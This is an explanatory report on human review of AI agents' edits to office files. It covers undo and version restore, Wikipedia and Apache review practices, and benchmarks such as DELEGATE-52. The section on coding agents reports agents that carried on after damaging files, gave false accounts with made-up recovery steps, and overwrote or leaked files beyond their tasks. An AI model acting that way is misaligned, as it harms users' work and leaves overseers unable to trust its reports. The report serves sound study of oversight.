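These aids help more with finding edits than with recognising mistakes. Suppose Copilot adds next year's prices to the manager's budget and changes the total's formula to use them, but doesn't lower the growth rate, so the total is the same inflated figure as before. Excel highlights the new prices and the formula, and the history lists both. The growth rate is neither highlighted nor listed, because Copilot didn't change that cell.

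The aids also don't require anyone to look before the budget goes to the director, and if nobody opens the pane, a label in it doesn't affect whether people rely on the figure.

### Do people check finished work, and do they find the errors?

Most of the evidence on whether people check an AI's work comes from programmers. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers did little monitoring while coding agents worked and more often reviewed the results afterwards. That review may not be thorough. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, who described spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. It also cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

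None of these studies measured how often office workers read a change report. Programmers might check edits more than office workers do because they have better tools for comparing versions, or less because they can run the code to see whether it works.

The evidence is better on whether people recognise errors once they look. Wu and colleagues asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished tasks, such as screening three CVs and recording the evaluations in Google Sheets. Each of the five tasks contained an error. In two, the prompt had left out or misstated a requirement, and in the other three, the agent had misunderstood or failed to follow one. Participants reviewed some tasks through an ordinary chat interface, with a checklist of steps and the final result. For others, they also had a graph of the agent's steps and could open each one to see its input and output.

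People understood the work better and found more errors when they had the graph. Sometimes they couldn't identify an error from the final result alone. This makes sense for a task like screening CVs, where a neat table of evaluations can look just as convincing when the agent has applied the wrong criteria. Participants succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so reading one summary carefully probably isn't enough. The researchers had also asked them to review the work, which a busy office worker might not do.

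More detail doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when reviewing lists and summaries of an agent's steps, and felt overwhelmed by long ones. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Many participants checked the agent by doing the task themselves in a browser, which may well be a good way to find errors but uses up most of the time the agent saved.

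The Excel study by Sabouri and colleagues is the closest to office editing. People found an average of 1.75 issues per session with the agent that edited directly and then summarised its changes, and 2.12 with Pista, which paused at each step. This difference is small for a study of 16 people, and the counts include issues that the tool detected. The difference was clearer when the researchers asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why. Their explanations contained an average of 2.9 relevant points after direct editing and 4.4 after Pista, a statistically significant difference.

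A user who can't explain an edit on the day it is made may struggle to answer a colleague's question about it three weeks later. However, participants met only about half of the task's requirements with either agent, so many problems remained when the sessions ended.

### Wikipedia: publish first or hold for review

Wikipedia has faced the same choice with human editors, on a much larger scale. On most of its language editions, an edit appears at once and other volunteers revert it if they think it is bad. Some editions instead use Flagged Revisions, software that holds edits from less trusted people until a volunteer approves, corrects or reverts them. Until then, readers see the last approved version of the article.

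People without accounts always have to wait for their edits to appear. Those with accounts can earn enough trust for their edits to appear immediately, which on German Wikipedia takes at least 300 edits and 30 comments. Each Wikipedia edition can adjust these rules, as *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) describes.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared the 12 months before 17 editions adopted the system with the 12 months after. They counted an edit as rejected if someone reverted it, and as visible if readers could see it before the revert. They reported changes in standard deviations, which measure how much each edition's monthly figures varied. A figure that dropped from one steady level to another halfway through the two years would fall by about two standard deviations.

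| Editors | Change in visible rejected edits | Change in total edits |
|---|---|---|
| Without accounts | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| Making their first edit with an account | −1.76 | 0.00 |
| Returning, with accounts | −0.35 (not significant) | −0.29 (not significant) |
| All | −1.27 | −0.32 (not significant) |

Holding edits by new and anonymous editors for approval kept most of the rejected ones out of readers' sight. This follows partly from the design, since readers can't see an edit until a reviewer approves it. But it also suggests that reviewers didn't simply approve everything, because readers would then have seen the bad edits until someone reverted them.

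The measure has two important gaps. It counts an edit that was visible for one minute the same as one visible for a month, so it doesn't show how much harm publishing first did. It also leaves out bad edits that nobody reverted, and there were probably some. When an edition switched the system on, reviewers also had to check older edits by untrusted users, and reverts jumped that month. Apparently, some bad edits had stayed in articles until the software showed them to a reviewer.

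Tran and colleagues found little sign of the side effects that Wikipedia's volunteers had feared. People without accounts may have edited less, but total editing didn't fall significantly. The share of edits that volunteers reverted hardly changed either, so the prospect of review doesn't seem to have made people edit more carefully. The study may have missed changes smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

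Edits by people without accounts waited a median of two hours for review on German Wikipedia, which had almost 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. This part of the evidence applies directly to the manager's pending suggestions, since she is their only reviewer.

Wikipedia's success in catching bad edits is less likely to carry over to an office agent. Many bad edits on Wikipedia are vandalism or obvious mistakes, which a stranger can recognise, whereas the agent's shortened section 4 reads well. Wikipedia's reviewers also check other people's work, while the manager is checking a job she asked for and wants finished. Past edits are also a weaker reason to trust an agent than a Wikipedia editor, because three hundred correct date changes are little evidence that the agent's next deletion won't remove somebody's rights.

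Reviewers have less reason to worry about discouraging an AI agent than a human contributor, because the agent will keep proposing edits however many they reject. But they might get tired of reviewing the edits and stop using the agent.

### Apache: review before or after the change

The volunteers who maintain Apache, a widely used program for delivering web pages, have used both designs side by side. In review-then-commit, a developer emails a proposed change to a mailing list, and it enters the shared code only after others accept it. In commit-then-review, a trusted developer adds the change first and others check it afterwards. The project's software automatically emails every change made this way to a list, showing which lines are different.

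Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, examined Apache's records from 1996 to 2005.

| | Review-then-commit | Commit-then-review |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Trusted developers |
| Changes | About 4,600 proposed | About 32,000 made |
| Share that received a reply | 74% | 8% |
| Length of review, other things equal | Baseline | 37% shorter |
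| Issues discussed, other things equal | Baseline | 26% fewer |

By custom, developers replied to a change only when they had something to add, so the 8% of changes that drew a reply were usually ones where someone had spotted a possible problem. For the other 92%, silence could mean that an expert had read the change and found nothing wrong, or that nobody had read it, and the records don't show which. Reviews rose and fell with the number of changes (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that reviewers kept up, despite one Apache developer's fear that the practice would turn into "commit-then-whatever".

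The comparisons of time and issues cover only changes that received a reply, and they adjust for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and people's experience. Reviewers may have found fewer issues after changes were applied because they looked less closely, or because trusted developers made fewer mistakes for reasons the adjustments didn't account for.

When people did respond to a change already in the code, they did so quickly. Across Apache and three other projects, the median time to the first reply was between 1.9 and 4.0 hours, and only 2% to 3% of issues came up after more than a week. These figures cover only problems raised in replies to the automatic email. They leave out a fault that a user reported separately a year later, for example, so they don't show what share of all errors developers found within a week. They suggest that if nobody notices a problem in the first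 few days, this kind of review is unlikely to find it.

Unanswered changes were also a problem under review-then-commit. About a quarter of proposed changes to Apache received no reply, and across the six projects the share ranged from 3% to 66%. Developers said they would rather ignore a change than rush the review and miss a serious flaw. Ignoring changes protects the code but leaves good ones unused, as happened with the 18 suggestions the manager never got to.

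Apache's reviewers worked in much better conditions than someone checking an agent's edits alone. The software gave them a complete record instead of the author's summary. A small group of experienced people did much of the reading, and the most active reviewers took part in 72% of the reviews of changes already made. The changes were small, with a median of 12 to 35 lines in the projects studied. Most users of the server would encounter a new fault only in the project's next release, so reviewers usually had some time to find it.

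The manager gets 30 edits at once with the agent's summary, and her staff may follow the new policy immediately. An organisation could copy some of Apache's practice by having the application send the full comparison to two or three colleagues who know the policy well. That would help only if they treated reading it as part of their job.

Apache's rules, which Apereo's *Voting Considerations* reproduces, let developers change the current version before review, as long as nobody objects, but require agreement before any change to an older version. This may be because developers work in the current version every day and are likely to run into each other's mistakes, while few of them look at the old code. Many office files are more like the older versions. People may not open a remote working policy for months, and when they do, it is often because they need to rely on it.

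## How far does restoring an earlier version limit the damage?

If the manager can reverse any edit in seconds, asking her to approve it first seems to waste her attention. In the earlier example, she spent 36 minutes reviewing all 30 edits to the policy, and 28 of them were fine. If the agent made all 30 and she then reversed the two bad ones at a minute each, she would need only two minutes. She could also let the agent try a bolder rewrite, since she could easily restore the earlier version. Reviewing edits beforehand also protects her less than it seems to, because people miss many of the bad ones.

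This is the best case for applying edits at once and reporting them afterwards. It holds only if the manager finds out which two edits are bad and reversing them puts everything back as it was.

### Undo instead of warnings

Interface designers made the same case long before AI agents. Salon (2000) described Jef Raskin's observation that people get used to questions such as "Are you sure?" and click OK out of habit, even when they should click Cancel. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, said he had never read such a box, changed his mind and clicked No, and asked readers whether they ever had.

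Raskin's son Aza turned the point into a rule in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, a 2007 article in the web design magazine A List Apart. He argued that people inevitably form habits, so after enough identical warnings they close a file and click OK in a single gesture. A more prominent warning, he said, only makes people want to get rid of it faster. When a warning demands effort, as when the game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, people concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they want to delete anything. He concluded that since people will make mistakes anyway, software should let them undo those mistakes. His model was Gmail, which deletes a message at once, offers an undo link, and keeps the message in the trash as a second chance.

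Studies of people reviewing AI output support Raskin's point about habit, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But students who had to write reasons rejected more of the flawed suggestions, which is evidence against his claim that effort doesn't help. Effort probably helped the students because a reason has to be about the suggestion, whereas a player can type a character's name without thinking about the deletion.

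A bigger problem for the argument is that Raskin was writing about people who throw away their own work. They usually realise their mistake straight away, almost always within a second or two according to one of his readers. The manager didn't delete the exemption herself, so she never has that moment of realisation. Raskin had a similar problem when he deleted the wrong event from Google Calendar and couldn't tell what he had lost. An undo command would have restored the event, but only because he already knew something was missing.

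Another reader sometimes deleted other people's text by accident when working on shared files in Gobby, a collaborative text editor that had no undo. He wondered whether everyone should be able to undo a mistake or only the person who made it, and what should happen if someone had already typed where the deleted text had been.

### Three ways to go back

Undo works best in the first few minutes after the agent finishes. By default, Office can undo up to the last 100 actions, even after the file is saved, according to Microsoft's *Undo, redo, or repeat an action*. But undo starts with the latest action. If the manager has since spent half an hour rewriting page one, she has to undo her own work before she can undo the agent's.

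Excel users have only recently been able to undo changes made by other companies' agents. Changes made by third-party add-ins used to clear the whole undo list, including the user's own earlier actions. Microsoft's *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins* (2025) says that users can now undo most of what these add-ins do.

In a shared file, the result of an undo also depends on who uses it. *Local undo* goes back to the state before that user's last action, while *global undo* goes back to the state before anyone's last action. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) tested six shared editors, including Google Sheets and the web version of Excel, and reports that most such software uses local undo. The paper suggests this is because global undo relies on people being aware of what others are changing while they work, which is a lot to assume.

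Local undo usually protects colleagues from each other. But if a colleague spots the missing exemption and presses Ctrl+Z, he removes his own last sentence and leaves the agent's deletion in place. Local undo can also overwrite someone else's work when two people change the same thing. Suppose the agent changes the growth rate in the manager's budget from 8% to 3%, and a colleague then corrects it to 4%. If the manager now undoes the agent's edit, local undo as the paper defines it returns the cell to 8%, erasing the colleague's correction.

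Version restore reaches much further back but is less precise, because it also removes every later edit. However, Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of a file stored in OneDrive* explains that OneDrive keeps the replaced version in the list, so anyone who loses work in a restore can open that version and copy the work back.

Copying only the missing passage from the old version is often better than restoring all of it, and the manager could do this with the exemption. Omu (2025), in *View or restore previous versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot Pages*, recommends this for reusing sections of an old page without overwriting current work. The method suits prose, where one sentence rarely depends on another. In a workbook, the manager would also have to check every formula that uses the pasted cells.

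Selective rollback reverses chosen edits and keeps the rest, including edits that people made later. *Just Undo It* (2024), a paper on undo in shared virtual reality, traces the idea to Prakash and Knister, whose designs let users undo only the changes to certain objects or within one region. Later researchers wanted to let users undo actions out of order, with the software tracking which actions depended on others. The log of changes in Google Docs contains much of the information this would need. In principle, software could replay the log without the agent's entries, but if a colleague had corrected a sentence the agent wrote, the software would have to decide what to do with the correction once the sentence was gone.

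### How long the old versions last

In Microsoft 365, version history works only for files stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, according to Microsoft's *View previous versions of Office files*, so a workbook saved only on the manager's laptop has no version history. For files in the cloud, the limits on version history depend on the type of account and the administrator's settings.

| Setting | What Microsoft keeps |
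|---|---|
| Personal account | The last 25 versions |
| Work account, default for new libraries | Up to 500 versions, with no time limit |
| Work account, automatic | Up to 500 versions: all of them for 30 days, then hourly until day 60, daily until day 180, and weekly after that |
| Work account, manual with an expiry date | Versions within a set number and a set age |

Microsoft's *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts* gives the default, although Microsoft recommends the automatic setting. Its OneDrive instructions give a flat limit of 30 days, which doesn't match the longer periods in its administrator guides and may apply mainly to personal accounts. According to the same instructions, an administrator may have turned off versions altogether. Few users will know which of these rules applies to their file.

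The expiry setting is the riskiest for a document that people seldom open. Microsoft warns that under this setting, a file with no recent edits can lose all its old versions. Suppose the manager's organisation keeps versions for six months, and nobody edits the policy after the agent does. If an employee asks about the exemption in the eighth month, the current text doesn't contain it and the earlier version no longer exists. Under the automatic setting, a weekly version from before the edit should still exist, although it could be several days older than the text the agent edited.

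When a version limit deletes a version of a file, that version doesn't go to the recycle bin. SharePoint ignores the limits for files under a retention policy or a legal hold, as Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive* explains. An organisation that relies on restoring versions to undo agents' errors should therefore check that versions last longer than it usually takes to notice those errors.

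### Can Excel reverse only Copilot's edits?

According to *Copilot in Excel*, a September 2026 Microsoft announcement reposted on Windows 11 Forum, Copilot can find the changes a user describes and help reverse only those the user chooses. Microsoft gives the example of a request to undo one colleague's Copilot-assisted changes from the past week but keep his manual edits. The user can also ask Copilot to highlight all its edits in green first, which would be sensible before reversing any of them.

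Microsoft's support instructions for the same feature are more cautious. They cover summarising changes and finding out who made them, but not undoing them. To restore multiple changes, Microsoft directs users to Version History, which restores the whole file. The Show Changes pane has no button for this either, and Office Watch, a site about Microsoft Office, found no undo or revert option beside individual entries in an older version of the pane. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026) announced that the pane would group Copilot's edits into summary cards, at first only for people testing early releases on Windows. The cards make it easier to see what Copilot did, but the announcement doesn't mention reversing a whole group.

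To reverse only some changes in Excel, the user has to ask Copilot. Copilot must interpret the request, look up the old values in the change history and write them back, and somebody should check these new direct edits too. It can probably restore only what the history holds, and the history leaves out charts, formatting and some previous values.

Even with a complete record, people can't always undo an edit without breaking later work. If Copilot enters 12,600 for next year's rent and the manager corrects it to 126,000, undoing Copilot's edit should leave 126,000 in the cell. But if she writes a new formula that uses Copilot's figure, removing the figure leaves the formula without its input. Accepting two edits out of three raises the same problem, except that here people have had time to add work that depends on all three.

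### Colleagues can use an edit before anyone reviews it

With autosave on, users have very little time to undo an AI edit before others can see it. In a set of answers about Excel from earlier in 2026, Microsoft explained that Copilot's changes save automatically as it runs, and that anyone with access "can see and use" them, whether they are in the workbook at the time or open it later. Microsoft also noted that users can roll changes back, and advised them to work on a copy of critical workbooks.

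That advice doesn't appear in the September 2026 version of the answers, where Microsoft says only that users can undo changes or view earlier versions. The risk remains, because colleagues can still see the changes once they are saved.

Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests the lighter precaution of turning autosave off when experimenting with Copilot, which brings back the option of closing the file without saving. Excel also has a pane, described in Microsoft's *Get help with unsaved changes in Excel*, that shows changes not yet uploaded to the cloud. The manager could use it to review the agent's edits before her colleagues receive them, though it has much the same gaps as the change history. She would have to turn autosave off before making the request, and the longer she delayed saving, the more of her colleagues' new work she would have to reconcile with the agent's.

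A copy gives stronger protection, because the agent can't change the original. But if the manager takes the total from the copy and emails it without checking, the director still gets the same wrong figure.

### A shared budget from 9:00 to 14:00

Suppose the manager's budget workbook is on SharePoint with autosave on, and she shares it with a colleague.

- At 9:00, the agent fills column C with next year's contract prices and changes the total to use them. It leaves the growth rate at 8%, so the total rises from 540,000 to 567,000. The correct figure is 540,750.
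- At 10:00, the colleague starts an hour's work on a new sheet, dividing the contract prices among four departments. His formulas refer to column C.
- At 11:00, the manager emails the total of 567,000 to her director.
- At 14:00, the colleague notices that the budget counts the price rises twice.

They now have several ways to put it right.

| Action at 14:00 | Total in the workbook | The colleague's hour of work | Figure in the director's email |
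|---|---|---|---|
| Manager uses undo | 540,000 | Still there, but his formulas return zero | 567,000 |
| Restore the version from before 9:00 | 540,000 | Missing from the current file; he can copy it from the replaced version | 567,000 |
| Reverse all of the agent's edits selectively | 540,000 | Still there, but his formulas return zero | 567,000 |
| Reverse only the change to the total | 540,000 | Intact | 567,000 |
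| Change the growth rate to 3% by hand | 540,750 | Intact | 567,000 |

The manager can use undo only if she has kept the workbook open since 9:00, and doing so also removes anything she has done in it since then. If the colleague presses undo, he starts reversing his own work on his sheet.

Restoring the earlier version creates more work than the table suggests. The colleague can recover his sheet from the replaced version, but its formulas need the prices in column C, which the restore removed. He has to copy those over as well, and by doing so he puts back half of what the agent did, by hand.

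Selective rollback keeps the colleague's sheet in the file, but reversing all the agent's edits empties the column he built it on. Reversing only the change to the total avoids this, but whoever does it has to know how the colleague's formulas depend on the agent's edits, which is most of what they would need to know to fix the budget properly.

None of the reversals gives the correct total, because the agent's mistake was failing to make an edit. Restoring the earlier version brings back the old estimate. The best repair is to change one cell, which takes a few seconds once somebody understands the error. If the agent had instead typed a wrong number over a right one, rolling back that cell would have fixed the error completely. So when an agent has done half of a job, how easily its edits can be reversed is a poor guide to how much work the repair will take.

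The last column is the same in every row. The manager can send a correction, which limits the harm if the director hasn't opened the first email. If the director has already promised the extra 26,250 to another team, someone has to take it back. The error had to be found by 11:00, and every method in the table came three hours too late.

Holding the edits for approval would have helped if they had still been pending at 11:00. The manager would then have emailed 540,000, only 750 too low, and the colleague would have had no new prices to divide. But if the manager had accepted the edits unread at 9:05, the rest of the day would have gone just as it did.

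### When coding agents damage files

Nobody seems to have published comparable records for office agents, but some exist for coding agents, which work directly with the files on a programmer's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Most were fault reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws.

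Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The figures on consequences cover only the 207 reports in the first two groups, and each figure excludes cases where the answer was unknown.

| | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| **Recovery** | |
| Easy | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
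| Not fully possible | 40% |
| **When the user noticed** | |
| Immediately | 83% |
| Later | 10% |
| Remained unaware | 8% |

The 40% consists of 23% in which the user lost everything affected and 17% in which part of it survived. These are shares of published complaints, so they don't measure how often agents damage files or how often that damage is permanent. Someone who loses a folder of family documents is more likely to write about it than someone who gets a file back in ten seconds.

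The figures on noticing are probably biased in the opposite direction. The true share of problems that users notice at once is likely below 83%, because people can't complain about damage they haven't found. The cases in which users remained unaware came from security researchers, who typically described the silent theft of passwords and similar secrets. Zhong and colleagues mention that users can miss deleted code when the deletion also removes an error message.

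Noticing the damage at once was often not enough to undo it. Recovery was easy when programmers could fetch the old file from git, a version control system, and harder when they had to search backups. Users lost part of their work when they hadn't yet saved it to git, and all of it when they had no backup of personal files. The researchers therefore built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user commits them.

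Office files in cloud storage usually have earlier versions, so their owners should be better able to recover when an agent overwrites something. Overwriting and similar changes accounted for 44% of the harm in the reports, and deletion for another 39%. In one case an agent destroyed documents stored in iCloud, so cloud storage does not guarantee that files are safe.

Users also couldn't count on the agent to tell them that something needed reversing. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, in one case with made-up recovery steps. Users who ask an agent to roll back its own edits therefore have good reason to compare the file with an earlier version afterwards.

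The remaining 17% of the harm was the exposure of secrets such as passwords and access keys. Restoring a backup does not undo this harm, because someone else has already read the file. A programmer can cancel a leaked password and create a new one, but the manager could do nothing similar about leaked news of the office closure.

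## What happens when a task runs long and touches many files?

Suppose the manager's organisation redefines a remote worker as someone who works at home at least two days a week, rather than one. The change affects 40 files, including policies, forms, standard letters and budgets, and she asks the agent to update them all. If each file needs 15 edits, she has 600 decisions to make, which take two hours at 12 seconds each.

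The 12 seconds cover only finding an edit and choosing a button. In the earlier example, reading and checking brought the average to 1.2 minutes per edit, so reviewing all 600 would take 12 hours. Few people would spend a day and a half checking work they had delegated, so she will probably read the first few files and accept the rest. If the agent makes mistakes as often as it did in the policy, where two of the 30 edits were bad, about 40 of the 600 will be bad.

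### Edits that depend on pending edits

One-by-one approval also holds up the agent. In the single policy, it could write all 30 suggestions before the manager looked at any. Here it can't count the remote workers for the equipment budget until it knows whether she accepts the new definition. If it waits for her answer, the job could take days. In the week-long study by Lehmann and colleagues, accepted suggestions had waited 20 minutes on average, and one such wait per file would add up to more than 13 hours.

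The agent could instead carry on, assuming that she will accept everything. An edit in the thirtieth file might then depend on five earlier edits that are still pending. If each has a 93% chance of being good, as in the policy, the chance that all five are good is only about 71%. When she rejects one, the later edits built on it are wrong too, and the software may have no record of which edits those are. Accepting two edits out of three caused the same problem inside one workbook. Across 40 files, she might decide on the definition on Monday and not reach the budget that uses it until Thursday.

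### How small losses add up

Letting the agent work without approval removes the delay, but mistakes can accumulate unseen. Suppose each round of editing damages 2% of the text that is still intact. About 82% of the document would be intact after ten rounds, and about 67% after 20. In a 12-page policy, the damage would grow from about a quarter of a page after the first round to more than two pages after ten.

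The formula applies only if every round does the same proportional damage, nobody repairs any of it, and the agent keeps editing the same text. If the agent edits each of the 40 files once, each file keeps 98%, regardless of the number of files. Long tasks often involve both kinds of work. For example, an agent may draft a document, reorganise it, update it, and copy its figures into the next one.

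### Twenty edits with nobody checking

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how much damage accumulates. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

DELEGATE-52 pairs every edit with its reversal, so it can measure damage without the correct version of the edited document that researchers normally need for comparison. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it merges those files back into one, in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original accounts, so any difference in content counts as damage. Each test chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. The model also received related documents that it didn't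 need, as an agent searching a company's files often would.

The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field so harmless rewording would not count as damage. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips 20%. A model can write 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg without losing points, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score severely.

All 19 models damaged the documents, which had lost 50% of their content on average by the end. With the three best models, the documents lost about 25%.

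| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The losses grew more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8% in every round trip, it would have finished with 72%. One possible reason is that a model can't lose the same passage twice. Another is that most sets had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some edits were repeated. But the losses continued when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60%.

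These averages don't show how unevenly the damage fell. Models reproduced the document almost perfectly in some round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Losses of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for about 80% of all the damage, and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included at least one by the end. So if an agent of this kind worked through the manager's 40 files, she might find most of them in good order and a few badly damaged, and checking three at random would probably miss the damaged ones.

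The stronger models' errors are also hard to see. Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a reader might notice from a missing section or a shorter file. The stronger models mainly introduced errors into content without removing it, so a damaged budget could still have all its original rows.

The damage depended on the task and the length of the document. Most models could edit Python code almost without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse at splitting, merging and categorizing material than at making small local changes. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of the content of a 1,000-token document (roughly 750 words), but 60% of one ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which is a good reason to give an agent only the files it needs.

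### How far the result applies to office agents

DELEGATE-52 sets harsher conditions than ordinary office work does. Nobody reviewed the documents between steps, so an error in the second interaction stayed in the document for the other 18. In the main test, the models also had no editing tools and had to write out each changed file in full. Copilot or Claude in Word can replace one sentence without rewriting the pages around it.

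Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their final scores were about six points lower on average than without tools, although GPT 5.4 lost only three. The researchers describe this setup as basic, and the models still often wrote files out by hand. We can therefore infer little about a well-built office agent from this result, except that giving a model tools does not solve the problem by itself.

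The method also leaves out edits that nobody can reverse. For example, a model can't restore a shortened policy without the missing text, so the test can't measure whether the model made good cuts.

The researchers work at Microsoft, which published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, after the paper attracted attention. The note puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, and for Python at under 1%. Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test and says it didn't measure whether models completed tasks or satisfied users. Microsoft also says production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no figures for how much these measures help in Copilot.

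The test's scores are a poor guide to what agents do now, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested and progress had already been fast. Only 16 months separate GPT 4o, which finished with 14.7%, from GPT 5.4. The scores are still good evidence that a model's first few edits don't predict how it will do over a long task. For example, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, but GPT 5 finished at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

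*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) provides more recent evidence from real Office formats. Wu and Wu used their 170-task benchmark, OfficeEditBench, to test two Chinese products, WorkBuddy and Doubao, and OpenAI's Codex running a model labelled gpt-6-sol. To pass, a product had to make every required change and leave all protected content alone.

| Tasks passed | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
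|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit to one file (50 tasks) | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Business edit, sometimes to linked files (70 tasks) | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Workbook, presentation and document together (50 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the products passed any task that spanned three files, although they nearly always delivered files that opened. No output contained all the required updates, and most outputs, including all 49 sets that Codex delivered, also failed the check that text outside the requested changes stayed the same.

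Some of WorkBuddy's failures on the middle group of tasks closely resemble the manager's problems. In one, it correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice. In another, it changed a rule so that a flight 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but left such a flight marked as on time elsewhere in the document.

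The zeros don't mean the files were useless, since the products' average scores for partial completion on the three-file tasks ranged from 44 to 51 out of 100. The automatic checks can also reject legitimate wording, and nobody judged whether the results were acceptable. All eight of Codex's failures on the small edits came from making a hidden worksheet visible, which users might not mind. The 50 hardest tasks are variations on four scenarios, so they are less varied than 50 unrelated tasks would be.

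Two other benchmarks give similar results. In *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of editing in Word documents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything outside the target intact in 89.6% of cases under one condition. At that rate, about four of the manager's 40 files would contain a change she hadn't asked for. A Snorkel AI benchmark tests agents as they extend the same program in stages. GPT-6 Astra, on its best listed run, solved 69% of the stages on the core score but 16% on the strict one. That benchmark tests code, which can fail for reasons that don't arise in a policy.

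### Approving a plan first

The manager could approve a plan instead of approving 600 edits or none. Microsoft introduced plan mode in Excel in April 2026 for multi-step and high-impact changes. Copilot lists its intended steps and the data it may use, and the user can adjust the plan before anything in the workbook changes. Copilot also makes a step-by-step plan in its default editing mode, according to Microsoft, so the main difference is that the default mode doesn't wait for confirmation before starting work.

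Notion's *Plan Mode*, released on May 7, 2026, works similarly. The agent asks a few clarifying questions, sometimes as multiple choice, and then writes a plan page for the user to approve. Notion recommends it for edits to several pages, updates to many database rows, and ambiguous requests.

A plan suits the 40-file job because one misunderstanding could affect every file. The agent might not know whether staff who already work from home one day a week keep their current rights. If it guesses wrong, it will repeat the mistake in the forms, letters and budgets. The manager could answer that question in one sentence before the work starts, which would prevent more bad edits than hours of checking.

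Reviewing a plan does much less to prevent errors in carrying it out. The models in DELEGATE-52 had instructions for what to do and still damaged the documents. WorkBuddy's plan for the payment deadline could have read "change the deadline to 30 days after acceptance", and a sensible reviewer would have approved it. Approving a good plan might even make the manager check the finished files less carefully, because she has already agreed to the work.

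The plan would be more useful if software enforced it. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets out an agent's permission to edit in a contract. The contract specifies the version of the files the agent started from, the files it may change, the maximum number of lines it may change, and exact passages that must remain. In one example, the agent may change a paper's title, but it must keep the author's name and alter no more than two lines of one file. If the finished edit breaks any of these rules, the software does not save it.

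A contract for the manager's policy could protect the sentence about staff hired before 2020, but somebody would have to know that the sentence mattered. RevGuard has one language model draft the contract and another review it. Contracts can also be too strict. On a set of document-editing tasks, agents succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts under contracts written by the tasks' designers and in 46 of 48 under contracts written by the models. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this difference to tight contracts that led agents to give up on legitimate edits.

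### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a long task when the software saves the state of the files, pauses for review, or both. UCSB Library's teaching material on coding agents recommends saving a snapshot before and after each major change. If the agent goes wrong in the thirtieth file, the user can restore the snapshot taken after the twenty-ninth without losing the earlier work.

Adding a review partway through a long task does little to reduce accumulated damage if the reviewer catches the same share of errors each time. In the example where every round keeps 98% of the document, suppose she checks only the changes made since her last review and repairs half of the damage they did. About 91% of the document is intact at the end whether she reviews it after rounds five and ten or only after round ten. The extra review helps more if she catches a larger share of the errors in a smaller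 batch. She may well do so, since she has less to read and remembers more of what she asked for.

The bigger benefit is that the agent doesn't build on a mistake. If the manager checks the first file thoroughly, she spends 18 minutes on its 15 edits and can correct the agent's understanding before it starts on the other 39 files. An early checkpoint is probably more useful than one halfway through. It works best when the files checked first resemble the rest, so she might choose one policy, one letter and one budget instead of three policies.

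The agent can also decide when to pause. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use Claude Code and its other agent services. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Such pauses direct the user's attention to decisions that need a person. But an agent can ask only about problems it recognises, and the agent that deleted the exemption did not recognise that there was a problem.

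According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated check for risky actions blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. An office application could similarly stop for approval when an agent tries to edit a file outside the plan, or when a document suddenly becomes much shorter.

### Checking a sample

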